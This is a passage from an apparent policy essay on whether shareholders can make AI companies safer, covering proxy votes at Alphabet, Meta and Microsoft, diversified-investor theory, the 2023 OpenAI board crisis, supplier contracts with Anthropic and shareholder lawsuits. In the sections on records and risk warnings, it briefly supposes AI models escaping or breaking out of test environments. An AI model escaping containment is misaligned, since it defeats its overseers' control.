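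Alphabet's outside shareholders were willing to oppose the board on other subjects. On the same assumption, only 40.7% of the votes outside Class B approved executive pay, and nearly all of them supported equal voting rights. These shareholders were much less interested in what the AI proposals offered. Glass Lewis suggests that some shareholders may have opposed the charter proposal because audit committees already have too much to do, so a vote against it did not necessarily show indifference to the risk.

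Class B shares also make it harder to bring a proposal back. The thresholds for resubmission apply to the official result, which includes the founders' votes. To reach the 5% threshold at Alphabet, a proposal needs about 15% of the votes outside Class B. It needs about 46% to reach the 15% threshold and about 77% to reach the 25% threshold. The proposal for equal voting easily passes all three. If the rule remains in force, Alphabet could probably exclude all five proposals about AI and its data centres in 2027, including the data proposal that more than a third of votes outside Class B may have supported.

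Zuckerberg held 60.8% of the votes at Meta's 2026 meeting, where the data proposal officially received 10.2% support. If he cast all his votes against it, at least 26% of the other votes cast were in favour. In that case, a majority of those other votes could have been in favour only if other shareholders cast fewer than about 40% of the votes they held. The equal voting proposal officially received 26.5% support, and Glass Lewis estimates that most independent shareholders supported it.

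These are all estimates because Alphabet and Meta don't publish results by class of share. Illinois's state treasurer and the asset manager Schroders asked Meta to start doing so in a 2026 proposal listed by ICCR (2026), a coalition of mostly faith-based investors. Glass Lewis estimates that nearly half of the independent shareholders supported it. Meta already has the numbers, so publishing them would be an easy way to show when its founder has outvoted the other shareholders.

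### Amazon and Microsoft

Amazon and Microsoft give each share one vote, so their results need no such correction. AI proposals lose at both companies too. The most popular one at Amazon in 2026, the request about data centres and climate targets, received 18.4% support, with official totals of 1.44 billion votes for and 6.37 billion against.

Microsoft's latest completed meeting was in December 2025. Its shareholders rejected all six shareholder proposals, according to the results published by Microsoft (2025):

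| Report requested from Microsoft | Support |
|---|---|
| Data operations in human rights hotspots | 27.5% |
| Checks on human rights abuses by customers | 26.3% |
| Oversight of data used for AI | 13.4% |
| AI tools for oil and gas production | 8.8% |
| Possible censorship in its European security programme | 0.8% |
| Censorship in generative AI | 0.7% |

The two human rights proposals received about twice as much support as the next most popular one. They cited specific uses of the company's technology, such as the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's cloud to store surveillance data on Palestinians. Investors may find it easier to support a proposal about something that has already happened than one about a general weakness in oversight. If so, a proposal on catastrophic risk might get little support until after a serious accident.

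The data proposal got 13.4% at Microsoft, well below the 37.6% estimated for Alphabet's outside shareholders. Support may have been lower at Microsoft because it had already made a board committee responsible for AI. The Alphabet estimate may also be too high. Either way, founder control can't be the only obstacle, because proposals do no better at companies without it.

Microsoft's shareholders will vote again on a proposal about customer abuses on December 8, 2026. The 56 shareholders who filed it hold more than $300 million of stock, compared with about $80 million for the previous year's filers, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026). This year's filers made their case in a type of SEC notice that the SEC also proposes to abolish.

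A similar request has done better outside the main developers, at Palantir, which sells data analysis and AI software to governments. The same document quotes a Catholic congregation that filed a proposal there for an assessment of the company's effect on human rights. The congregation says 56% of the votes not held by insiders supported it.

### What the companies did

The change at Alphabet most likely to have come from a shareholder proposal is the Risk and Compliance Committee, which the board created in October 2025. The board cited the committee when it opposed the proposal on AI oversight, and *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* calls this the only case where a shareholder proposal can be said to have influenced the company.

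The dates don't suggest that the proposal led Alphabet to create the committee. The proposal criticizes changes that Alphabet made to the committee's charter in October 2025, so the shareholders finished writing it after the committee existed. A likelier cause is the settlement earlier that year of a shareholder lawsuit over antitrust violations, in which Alphabet agreed to set up a separate risk and compliance committee. The new committee met once in 2025. The shareholders also say that the October changes removed civil and human rights from the board committees' formal duties.

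In June 2026, six months after the proposal on customer abuses got 26.3% of the vote, Microsoft released a summary of its second review of how the Israeli military used its services. The vote may have helped to get the summary published, but press reports had prompted the review before shareholders voted. Microsoft also decided what went into the summary. Investor Advocates for Social Justice, which supports the proposal, complains that Microsoft did not explain the review's methods or say whether the military had used the surveillance data to choose targets in Gaza.

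Companies sometimes make a commitment to avoid a vote. The National Legal and Policy Center, the conservative group behind the data proposals at Alphabet and Meta, asked Microsoft to preserve shareholders' right to submit proposals. *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals* (Mr. CorpGov, 2026) reports that the two sides settled. Microsoft agreed to preserve that right through 2027, according to *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (Holloway, 2026), which was published a week after the SEC proposed to abolish the shareholder proposal rule. The agreement lets Microsoft's shareholders keep submitting proposals for at least one more season, but it doesn't change anything the company does with AI.

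Tesla's board has come closest to following its shareholders on AI. In November 2025, shareholders voted on whether the company should invest in Musk's xAI. About 1.06 billion votes were in favour and 916 million against, but more than 470 million abstained. Tesla counts abstentions as votes against, so the proposal failed. In January 2026, the company agreed to invest about $2 billion in xAI anyway.

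That is weak evidence of shareholder power, because Musk also wanted the investment and runs both companies. It does show that shareholders can use proposals to ask for faster AI development, just as they can use them to ask for caution.

### Can a losing vote still matter?

Many people who file these proposals don't expect to win. In *Shareholders Press Big Tech Over AI Energy Use and Climate Goals* (Raimonde, 2026), Kelly Poole of As You Sow, which files climate proposals at technology companies, says the percentage of votes a proposal wins matters less than the chance to signal concern and educate other investors. Jill Fisch, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, says drawing attention to a risk could affect a company's stock price. The article also credits shareholder campaigns with helping to persuade Netflix to elect its directors annually.

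There is good evidence that shareholder requests can change rules about shareholder rights. McRitchie points to proxy access, which lets large shareholders put their own board candidates in the company's proxy materials. It spread from 6 companies to about 800. But proxy access is a standard rule that a board can copy from another company, and anyone can check whether the board has adopted it. An AI company, by contrast, can publish a report on misinformation or data without changing how it builds its models.

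Investors for Paris Compliance, a Canadian group, set out to test whether investors could hold banks and large polluters to their voluntary climate promises. In May 2026 it announced that it was closing, having concluded that "this approach only works at the margins" without wider legal and regulatory action. AI companies' safety policies are also partly voluntary, and outsiders find it harder to check a model's safeguards than a power plant's emissions.

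Even if shareholders successfully requested a report, it would arrive too late for most release decisions. Shareholders must submit proposals at least 120 days before the anniversary of the previous proxy statement, so Alphabet's deadline for 2027 is in late December 2026. If a proposal passed in June 2027 and gave the company a year to respond, the report would arrive in mid-2028.

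## Would shareholders use more power to make AI safer?

Outside shareholders with enough votes to stop an AI company from releasing a model might still allow the release, because they profit when the company releases a popular model early. If someone later uses the model to attack hospitals, patients suffer most of the harm, and shareholders can lose only what their stock is worth.

When a company harms others without paying for it, economists call the harm an externality. Courts and regulators can make a company pay for some of this harm, but it can't pay out more than it has. A developer worth $1 trillion that caused $5 trillion of damage would leave other people to bear at least $4 trillion of it. Shareholders therefore have less reason than the public to guard against the worst accidents, even if the courts work perfectly.

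Some legal scholars think the largest funds are an exception. An index fund or a big pension fund is a diversified owner, meaning it holds a slice of the whole market. It owns stock in the AI developer, but also in the insurers, banks and shops that a major accident would hurt, so it might want the developer to be more careful than the founder does.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. An investor has a portfolio worth 100, with 5 in an AI developer and 95 in the rest of the market. The developer is deciding whether to delay a model for more safety testing. The delay would reduce the developer's value by 4%, which would cost the investor 0.2. It would also lower by one percentage point the chance of an accident that reduces the whole market's value by 30%. Avoiding a 1% chance of losing 30 is worth 0.3, so the investor would gain 0.1 on average from the delay.

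The founder also has 100, but all of it is in the developer. The delay costs the founder 4, and the lower risk is still worth only 0.3 to them.

| | Diversified owner | Founder |
|---|---|---|
| Amount in the developer | 5 | 100 |
| Cost of the delay | 0.2 | 4.0 |
| Value of the lower risk | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Net result | +0.1 | −3.7 |

On financial grounds alone, the diversified owner should favor the delay and the founder should oppose it. More generally, let *w* be the fraction of a portfolio in the developer, *c* the fraction of the developer's value that the delay costs, *p* the reduction in the chance of an accident, and *L* the fraction of the market's value that the accident would destroy. The delay is worth it to the investor when:

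*wc* < *pL*

With the numbers above, that is true for anyone who has less than 7.5% of their portfolio in the developer.

This result is sensitive to the estimated reduction in risk. If the delay cut the chance of an accident by only half a percentage point, the benefit would fall to 0.15 and the diversified owner should oppose the delay too. Nobody can estimate the risk from an AI model that precisely, so two honest fund managers could easily disagree about whether to support it.

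Real portfolios may also have far more than 5% at stake. If every AI company delayed its models and 30 of the investor's 100 lost 4% of its value, the investor would lose 1.2. To make up for this, the delay would have to cut the chance of the accident by more than four percentage points. A diversified investor could therefore reasonably want one reckless developer to slow down but oppose an industry-wide pause.

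### Is an AI developer more like a bank or an oil company?

In *Systematic Stewardship* (2022), Columbia law professor Jeffrey Gordon makes the general case for this kind of investing. He starts from the standard theory of diversification, in which owning many companies protects an investor against the failure of one, but not against a shock to the whole economy. He concludes that index funds should spend less effort on improving individual companies and use their votes to make such shocks less likely.

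Gordon's clearest example is Lehman Brothers, the bank whose collapse in 2008 spread losses through the economy. Someone who owned only Lehman stock might have liked its risky bets, because the possible profits were large and they could lose no more than the value of their stock. An index fund also owned the companies that Lehman's failure would hurt. He argues that if an activist investor pushes such a bank to take more risk, an index fund should side with cautious managers.

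Climate change is a harder case because no single company's emissions could cause the shock. If ExxonMobil cut its oil production, other producers, including state-owned ones that don't answer to index funds, could make up the difference. In a 2023 reply to critics, Gordon accepts that a diversified investor might therefore not support the cut, unless the investor expected the cut to help bring about government limits.

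An AI developer could resemble either Lehman or the oil company. If it is the only one with a model capable of causing an economy-wide disaster, restraining it would help, as it would have with Lehman. If competitors have similar models, customers could switch to them during a delay, as oil buyers would. The investor probably owns shares in some of those competitors and would recover part of the money lost to the delay, but the competitors' models would pose a similar danger. A delay at one company therefore reduces the risk mainly until the others catch up.

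The law is probably not the main obstacle. The law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock argue that corporate law expects directors to focus on their own company, not on their shareholders' other investments. Gordon replies that directors already make choices that suit diversified investors, and that the business judgment rule would protect a board that gave up profit to avoid harming others. He thinks the main question is whether shareholders would support such directors or vote them out.

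### What a portfolio leaves out

A diversified owner's interests still differ from the public's. *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (Tallarita, 2023) is about index funds and climate change, but most of its objections apply to AI. A fund's returns suffer when large companies are harmed, but not when small businesses or people are. Share prices might hardly move if criminals used an AI model to steal pensioners' savings, and they might rise if a model let big companies replace their workers cheaply.

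The gap is wider in poorer countries. Tallarita traced where the companies in BlackRock's thirty largest exchange-traded funds earn their revenue. India, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America have 52% of the world's population but accounted for only 8% of that revenue. A fund with those holdings would have little financial reason to worry about an AI accident that mainly hurt people in Lagos or Mumbai.

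Investors also care less about the distant future than society should. In a 2021 article, Tallarita imagines an index fund that owns 1% of the economy and could help prevent $1 trillion of climate damage in 2150. At a discount rate of 2% a year, which is within the range experts recommend for climate damage, the fund would pay up to $777 million today. At 7%, roughly the rate stock market investors use, it would pay only up to $1.6 million.

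This objection is weaker for AI because the harm could come much sooner. For a loss five years away, using a discount rate of 7% instead of 2% lowers the amount worth paying to prevent it by only about a fifth. An investor who expects dangerous AI within a few years therefore has much the same reason to act as a government with a longer view, at least for damage that would lower share prices.

Tallarita also found that many companies are beyond the funds' influence because they are private or have a powerful shareholder. At half of the twenty largest companies in the S&P 500, a founder or another main shareholder had a significant stake. Founders also have significant stakes in Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX. A diversified owner that wanted a delay at one of these three would need the founder's agreement, and the worked example suggests that the founder has the most to lose.

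### The people who vote the shares

Investors in an index fund mostly don't vote its shares. The fund's manager does, and the manager's income depends on fees. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a manager runs $1 trillion and charges 0.05% a year. A campaign for safer AI that raised the fund's value by 0.1% would be worth $1 billion to its investors but would bring the manager only $500,000 a year in extra fees. Competing funds holding the same stocks would gain just as much without paying for the campaign.

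*Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance* (Bebchuk and Hirst, 2019) argues that index fund managers have strong incentives to do too little as shareholders and to defer too much to company executives. It also finds that index funds' actual behavior largely fits this prediction. Some large funds may still be active, since a public pension fund or a government fund can have an explicit instruction to use its votes.

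A large manager also runs many funds whose investors want different things. A delay at Alphabet might help investors in a fund that covers the whole market and hurt those in a technology fund. Tallarita points out that the manager owes duties to both groups, so pushing for the delay would help one at the other's expense.

Gordon doesn't expect index funds to lead campaigns either. He recommends "rational reticence", in which they wait for other shareholders to make proposals and then vote on them. This would cost the funds little, but it only works if someone makes a proposal about the risk. The latest ballots at Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft had no proposal on catastrophic AI risk, so a fund that followed Gordon's advice had none to support.

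### Selling or voting

The manager of an index fund can't easily sell shares in a company they dislike, because the fund promises investors the returns of a published list of companies, such as the S&P 500. If the manager sold Alphabet and the stock then rose, the fund would fall behind the index. Savers can move their money to a fund that excludes Alphabet, but the manager of the original fund has to keep the stock while it remains on the list.

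Investors who are free to sell may not achieve much by selling. *Exit vs. Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2020) models a market in which some companies pollute and some investors care about the damage. When those investors sell a polluter's stock, its price falls, and people who don't care about pollution buy more of the stock. In the model, if 10% of investors sell, fewer than 10% of companies become clean.

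Voting works better in their model because a small shareholder gives up very little by voting for the public good. The economists assume that shareholders vote as if their vote will decide the result. Each shareholder then compares their personal loss with the benefit to society multiplied by how much they care about other people.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a delay would cost an AI developer 4% of its value and make society $10 billion better off after subtracting that cost. Someone with $1,000 of the stock would lose $40, so they should vote for the delay if they value a dollar to society at more than one 250-millionth of a dollar to themselves. A founder with $100 billion of the stock would lose $4 billion, so they would have to value a dollar to society at more than 40 cents to themselves to favor the delay.

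In the published version of *Exit versus Voice*, Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022) conclude that voting produces the best result for society if most investors care about others even slightly. If most are purely selfish, selling shares is more effective, though neither generally produces the best result. They also accept that voting can't work when one person holds a majority of the votes, and give Mark Zuckerberg as an example.

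In the model, shareholders vote directly on whether a company pollutes, and they know how much harm the pollution does. Actual shareholder proposals about AI mostly ask for reports, and an investor who cares about the public may still vote against one because they doubt a report would prevent any harm.

The model also suggests a partial solution to the problem of passive fund managers. A fund could attract socially responsible savers by promising to study each proposal and vote as they would want. Such a fund would have a commercial reason to take AI safety seriously, though it would need a lot of savers to influence a company the size of Microsoft.

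### What investors have pressed for

The largest funds have acted cautiously on AI so far. According to UAO Research (2026), Norway's $2.3 trillion sovereign wealth fund objected to the reappointment of one director, John Elkann, at Meta's annual meeting in May 2026 and published its reasons. All of Meta's directors kept their seats with at least 82% of the vote. Opposing a director is a stronger step than asking for a report, but voting against Elkann does not by itself show support for safer models.

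Voting records also leave out some of what funds do. UAO Research argues that private meetings with directors may matter more than votes on proposals. If so, large investors could have more influence than their votes suggest, but outsiders can't tell whether those meetings were about safety or profits.

Investors can also put pressure on a company by buying or selling its stock, and much of that pressure has favored more AI. Samsung lost more than $120 billion in market value as investors worried that it was falling behind in AI, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter published in the Harvard Law Review in 2025. But Meta's stock fell in October 2025 because investors thought it was spending too much on AI. In both cases, investors were worried about returns. A company that slowed down for safety could easily look to them like it was falling behind.

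Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a rare case of a developer risking business over how a customer might use its models. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August, a federal court in California found that one such designation was unlawful retaliation, but an appeals court upheld a parallel designation in September.

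Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested in June that some investors could pay less for Anthropic's stock because of its legal duty to consider the public, which the dispute had highlighted. A lower price would have made raising money more expensive for Anthropic, so its caution would have had a financial cost even without a shareholder vote.

Despite any such discount, Anthropic sold about $81 billion of stock to the public in November at $83 a share, and the price closed at $88.91 on the second day, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The buyers knew about the dispute, but they may have approved of Anthropic's position, or expected the company to make so much money elsewhere that the Pentagon didn't matter.

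### OpenAI in November 2023

The best-known case of investors and staff overruling an AI company's board followed Altman's dismissal from OpenAI on November 17, 2023. The directors said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They ran a nonprofit that controlled the whole organisation. They owed their duties to its mission, and investors had no vote in choosing them.

Microsoft's money and computers were more useful to it than a vote. It had agreed that January to invest $10 billion in OpenAI, and it supplied the computers on which OpenAI trained and ran its models. Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers. After the dismissal, Microsoft promised a job to every OpenAI employee who wanted one.

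More than 700 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. The promise of jobs there made the threat believable. If the directors refused, they might control a company with few staff while its former employees built the same models at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no authority. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in an interview published on November 21 that his company could carry on without OpenAI: "we have the compute, we have the data, we have everything."

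The employees also had a lot of money at stake. OpenAI had been planning to let them sell some of their shares. After the dismissal, outside investors began to pull out of the sale and considered valuing their own holdings at zero. The sale went ahead in February 2024, with Altman back in charge. The investment firm Thrive Capital bought the shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

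Altman returned after four days, and the directors who replaced his opponents came mostly from senior positions in government and technology. Microsoft later gained a non-voting observer seat on the board, which it gave up in July 2024 while regulators were examining the partnership.

Stokel-Walker reports that the independent review blamed the breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety. One of the departed directors said the aim had been to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission. That is compatible with the review but leaves more room for safety as a motive.

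If the review is right, the episode is weak evidence about what investors and staff would do in a dispute over safety, because nobody was asking them to accept a dangerous model. It is much better evidence of how much power they had. If the board had fired Altman for hiding a dangerous test result, some of the employees who signed the letter might have supported the directors, and Microsoft would have found it harder to offer jobs to people who wanted to release the model.

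### The "amoral drift" argument

The Harvard Law Review chapter argues from the OpenAI episode that AI companies have protected themselves against the wrong people. Its term "amoral drift" comes from Hart and Zingales, who used it to explain how listed companies abandon their social commitments.

In their account, a bidder offers to buy a clean company at a high price and make it more profitable by polluting. A small shareholder can't change whether the bid succeeds, so even one who dislikes pollution doesn't feel responsible for the result and sells. Directors who want to avoid such a bid may start polluting first. Founders can prevent this by giving shareholders less power, and OpenAI and Anthropic both did.

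But both companies also gave stock or a share of future profits to employees and to the businesses that supply their computing. The chapter calls these recipients "superstakeholders". They profit from risky growth as shareholders do, and they can cripple the company by withdrawing their labor or computing. Stock gives employees less reason to be careful, because those who earn only a salary could lose their jobs in a disaster and would not get rich from success.

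Companies could instead give employees more stock when they meet safety goals and less after an accident. According to the chapter, this idea has two problems. Someone has to measure safety, and whoever does controls everyone's pay. Stock awards also typically run for about three years, but a researcher's work might contribute to a disaster long after that.

Another proposal is for the company to raise money through bonds that it doesn't have to repay if it keeps its social promises. It could then pay staff and suppliers in cash. Finding enough people willing to lend on those terms would be difficult, given how much AI companies spend.

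The argument is weakest on motive. The chapter acknowledges that its account of what happened inside OpenAI is speculative. Even without owning any shares, employees might have signed the letter because they trusted Altman or because the board never properly explained its decision. A better test would compare employees who had a lot of stock with those who had very little.

There is also some evidence against drift at OpenAI. The chair of its safety committee said the committee met no resistance when it asked for two delays. People with valuable shares were apparently willing to accept these delays, though they might resist one that lasted a year.

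Stock market listings could also weaken the effect, because employees who can sell their shares on an exchange don't have to keep most of their wealth in one AI company. Those who sell their shares and put the money in index funds become diversified owners, with the same financial reasons for caution as other diversified owners.

Fried, the critic of Ben & Jerry's independent board, disagrees that more protection from investors would help. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), whose abstract appears on LexBlog, he and Idan Reiter extend his objection to OpenAI and Anthropic. They say the Ben & Jerry's board hurt investors and achieved the opposite of what it wanted. Ben & Jerry's is a single case from a different industry, so it can't settle the question for AI.

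### Leverage without votes

Large technology companies can influence AI developers through contracts even when they have no votes. In January 2025, staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition and consumer protection regulator, published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The study drew on internal documents from all five companies.

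The staff found that at least one agreement let the cloud company's executives consult with or advise the developer, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. Ordinary shareholders have neither right. Even after Microsoft gave up its observer seat at OpenAI, it was due to keep receiving information from the company. The staff also noted that some cloud companies had used their rights more than others.

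The terms of at least one partnership barred the developer from releasing a new model on its own service before offering it through its partner's cloud. This protects the partner's cloud sales, but presumably also means the partner learns about a model before the public does. A partner that cared about safety could use that time to ask for the model's test results.

The partnerships also make it expensive for developers to slow down. Cloud companies invest billions of dollars in developers, which agree to spend much of the money on the cloud companies' services. In April 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, and Anthropic committed to spending more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, according to InterCapital, an investment firm.

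By November, Anthropic had about $900 billion of long-term commitments, nearly all for computing, as Zinner reports from its final prospectus. About $70.7 billion of that was due within a year, or $194 million a day. Anthropic has to make these payments whether its newest model is on sale or in testing, so every month of delay costs it revenue without reducing most of its bills. This gives it a reason to release models quickly even if no supplier asks it to.

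Some investors also pay in stages. Fortune (2026) reported that Google committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic in April, $30 billion of it dependent on milestones. Amazon's $25 billion commitment included $20 billion that also depended on milestones. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, Amazon had $15 billion left to provide at the end of July, under an agreement that expires 30 months after a "liquidity event". If November's stock market listing counts as one, the agreement lasts until May 2029.

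When an investor pays in stages, the effect on safety depends on the milestones that trigger the payments. The chipmaker AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock as Anthropic received AMD's chips and put them to use. A long pause in training could delay those steps and the money tied to them, although the agreement wasn't meant to discourage pauses. A milestone based on passing an outside safety test would instead give the company a reason to be careful, and an investor that wanted more caution could ask for one.

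Several of these companies bought more stock when Anthropic listed. Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC together paid $26 billion in a private sale. Google's $10 billion and AMD's $2.5 billion replaced money they had promised to provide later. Broadcom, which bought about $1 billion of stock, also supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers to lend it money to pay the rent. None of the new shares carries a general vote.

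The listing probably made Anthropic less dependent on these companies in the short term. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion after fees, and its payments due over six months come to about $35 billion. It could therefore pause a major release for half a year and still pay its suppliers, even if it received no staged funding. Before the listing, a supplier that withheld money could have put it under much more pressure.

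Zinner points out that having these contractual rights doesn't mean a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. The suppliers' interests also differ. Broadcom and AMD generally earn more when Anthropic uses more equipment, which gives them a reason to favor growth. Google, which owned about 13.4% of Anthropic after the listing, loses money as a shareholder and a cloud supplier if a Claude release is delayed. But Google also sells Gemini, a competing model, so it could gain customers from the delay.

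## Can shareholders take safety failures to court?

Zuckerberg can outvote Meta's other shareholders, but he can't stop them from suing him. In 2018 some of them accused him and other directors of letting the company violate its users' privacy. The two sides settled in July 2025, on the second day of the trial, for $190 million. The money was for Meta itself, because this was a derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf, usually against its directors or officers.

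Someone who thinks an AI company has been careless about safety could bring the same kind of suit. They could also demand to see the company's records, sue for securities fraud if false statements about safety cost them money, or, at a PBC, sue over the directors' duty to balance profit against the public interest.

### Directors who ignore a central risk

Derivative suits over poor oversight follow a 1996 Delaware case about Caremark, a healthcare company. Shareholders have to show that the directors made no real effort to set up a system for hearing about a serious risk, or that they had a system and knowingly ignored its warnings. The directors must have acted in bad faith, so carelessness isn't enough. Shareholders normally also have to show that at least half the board couldn't judge the claim impartially, because otherwise the board decides whether to sue. They must also have owned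 stock when the failure happened, so someone who first bought Anthropic shares in November 2026 can't bring a derivative suit over a model the company released in October.

The Boeing case is the best model for a shareholder lawsuit over AI safety. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the board didn't regularly discuss it, and that managers had no set way of bringing safety problems to the directors. They also said the board treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. In 2021 a Delaware judge let the case go ahead, partly because safety is so central to an aircraft maker's business.

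The case settled before trial. Boeing received $237.5 million from its directors' insurers and agreed to add a director with safety expertise. The victims' families got none of that money and had to bring their own claims, because the shareholders' case was about Boeing's losses from the crashes.

An AI developer's board would struggle to argue that dangerous models are a side issue. But most developers have some system for reporting safety problems, so shareholders would usually have to prove that directors knowingly ignored problems reported to them. OpenAI's staff had seen suspicious activity during testing before the Hugging Face break-in in July, but there is no public evidence that they told the directors. If the directors weren't told, shareholders would have to argue that the reporting system itself was a sham, which is harder when a company has a safety committee and a written policy.

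These suits also work better when a company has broken the law. Delaware judges have been reluctant to hold directors liable for misjudging an ordinary business risk, even a disastrous one. If a developer released a risky model that no law prohibited, its directors could say they had only misjudged a business risk. New AI laws therefore help shareholders too, because a board that knew its company was violating a safety framework required by California law would be more likely to be held liable than one that ignored a voluntary promise.

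A 2024 case shows how narrow the duty is. James McRitchie, a defender of the shareholder proposal rule, sued Meta's directors for ignoring the harm the company did to its shareholders' other investments. The judge dismissed the case because directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that company, not as owners of the whole market. A diversified shareholder may therefore have good financial reasons to want an AI company to release a safer model, but no claim against its directors for releasing a less safe one.

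### Asking for the records

Shareholders usually need internal documents before they can bring a convincing oversight claim. Delaware lets any shareholder inspect certain records for a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing. They need some credible evidence of the wrongdoing, but don't have to prove it. Boeing's shareholders got hundreds of thousands of pages this way. They could also use omissions from the records, because a judge may infer that directors didn't discuss safety if the board's minutes never mention it.

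Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records in March 2025 with a law known as SB 21, after Musk and others moved companies out of the state. Shareholders can now generally get only formal records, such as board minutes and material given to directors, unless they have a much stronger case. An engineer's email saying that a model had escaped its test environment would probably stay private unless someone sent it to the board. The law also makes it easier for companies to protect deals with a controlling shareholder from lawsuits.

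Inspection is the cheapest of these routes and could reveal a problem before anyone gets hurt, but the evidence that justifies a request often comes from an accident or a news report. The company can also ask the shareholder to keep the documents confidential, so the public may learn nothing unless a lawsuit follows.

### False statements about safety

Investors who lost money because a company misled them can sue for securities fraud. They generally have to show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement about something important, and that they lost money because the truth came out. People who bought shares in a stock market listing can have an easier claim, because if the prospectus was misleading, they don't have to prove that the company intended to deceive them.

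A general promise to "take safety seriously" is usually too vague to sue over. A company that falsely said it had tested a model for hacking abilities would be much easier to sue. Listing on a stock exchange could therefore make it somewhat harder for a company to quietly break its safety policy, since shareholders could sue if it falsely told investors it was following the policy, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less.

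Risk warnings make these cases harder for shareholders to win. Anthropic's registration statement has more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, including a warning about "existential risks to humanity", according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that the filing plays down the danger and mentions existential risk only briefly. He may be right about the tone, but an investor who read even a brief warning before buying the stock would have trouble claiming that the company had not disclosed the risk.

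A warning can mislead investors if the company describes something as a possibility when it has already happened. In 2018 Alphabet found that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data, but it told investors in its next filings that its risks had not materially changed. Investors sued, a federal appeals court let the lawsuit proceed in 2021, and Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024. Investors could make the same argument against an AI developer that warned its models "could" break out of a test when one already had.

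But the payment depends on how far the stock falls. If criminals used a model to shut down a hospital and the developer's share price didn't move, its investors would have no loss to recover, even if the company had lied about its safeguards.

### Suing over a PBC's balancing duty

At Anthropic and OpenAI Group, shareholders can also argue that directors failed to balance profit, the interests of the people affected and the company's public purpose. Delaware lets PBC shareholders bring this claim only if they together own at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed, the lesser of 2% or $2 million of stock.

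*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's initial valuation was $1.5 trillion, so a 2% threshold would have required $30 billion of stock. Shareholders instead need only $2 million of stock, or about 24,100 shares at the $83 offer price given in *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026). Two hundred people with $10,000 of stock each could bring the case together.

| Type of suit | Minimum stake | Approximate value |
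|---|---|---|
| Derivative suit under Delaware's default rules | One share | $83 at Anthropic's offer price |
| Balancing suit at Anthropic | Lesser of 2% or $2 million | $2 million |
| Balancing suit at OpenAI Group | 2% | No market price |
| Derivative suit at SpaceX | 3% | $53 billion at its offer price |

Winning the case is the larger obstacle, because directors only have to make an informed, disinterested decision that isn't wildly unreasonable. Experts interviewed in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) say Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society. Ortutay calls the use of the public benefit structure by such valuable companies uncharted territory. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, says the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

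Directors who get the balance wrong will rarely have to pay damages, because Delaware lets a PBC's charter protect disinterested directors from monetary liability for this kind of mistake. The most useful thing shareholders could win is therefore a court order. In principle, a judge could order a board to reconsider a release before it happened, which makes this the only one of the four routes with a direct way to prevent harm. But shareholders would have to know about the decision before the release. OpenAI released Astra two days after confirming its Critical rating, and even a fast court would struggle to act in that time.

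Shareholders who think a company is too careful have the same right to sue. If Anthropic held back a profitable model for a year, investors with $2 million of stock could argue that its directors had given too little weight to their financial interests. The court would judge the directors by the same lenient standard, and the investors would probably lose.

### The suits so far

Shareholders don't yet appear to have sued an AI developer over its tests for dangerous abilities or its decision to release a model. The closest cases are against Alphabet. On November 11, 2026, shareholder Phil Rosen filed a derivative suit against 13 directors and officers, including Page and Brin. He alleges that the company trained its AI on pirated works and people's voiceprints, according to Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Shareholder Sues Pichai, Page, Brin and Board Over AI Training* (2026). Law360's *Alphabet Board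 Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* reports that the complaint blames the board for a "tidal wave of litigation" over copyright and biometric data. The allegations are unproven, and the defendants had not yet responded when Bot Mutiny described the complaint.

An Oklahoma police pension fund brought a similar case in September over Alphabet's record on privacy. The fund says the board ignored years of penalties and warnings, including more than $2 billion in costs from actions by state attorneys general, according to Bot Mutiny's *Oklahoma Law Enforcement Retirement System Sues Alphabet Directors* (2026). Both suits rely on harm that has already cost Alphabet money or led others to sue it. A shareholder worried about a disaster that hasn't happened yet has no such harm to cite.

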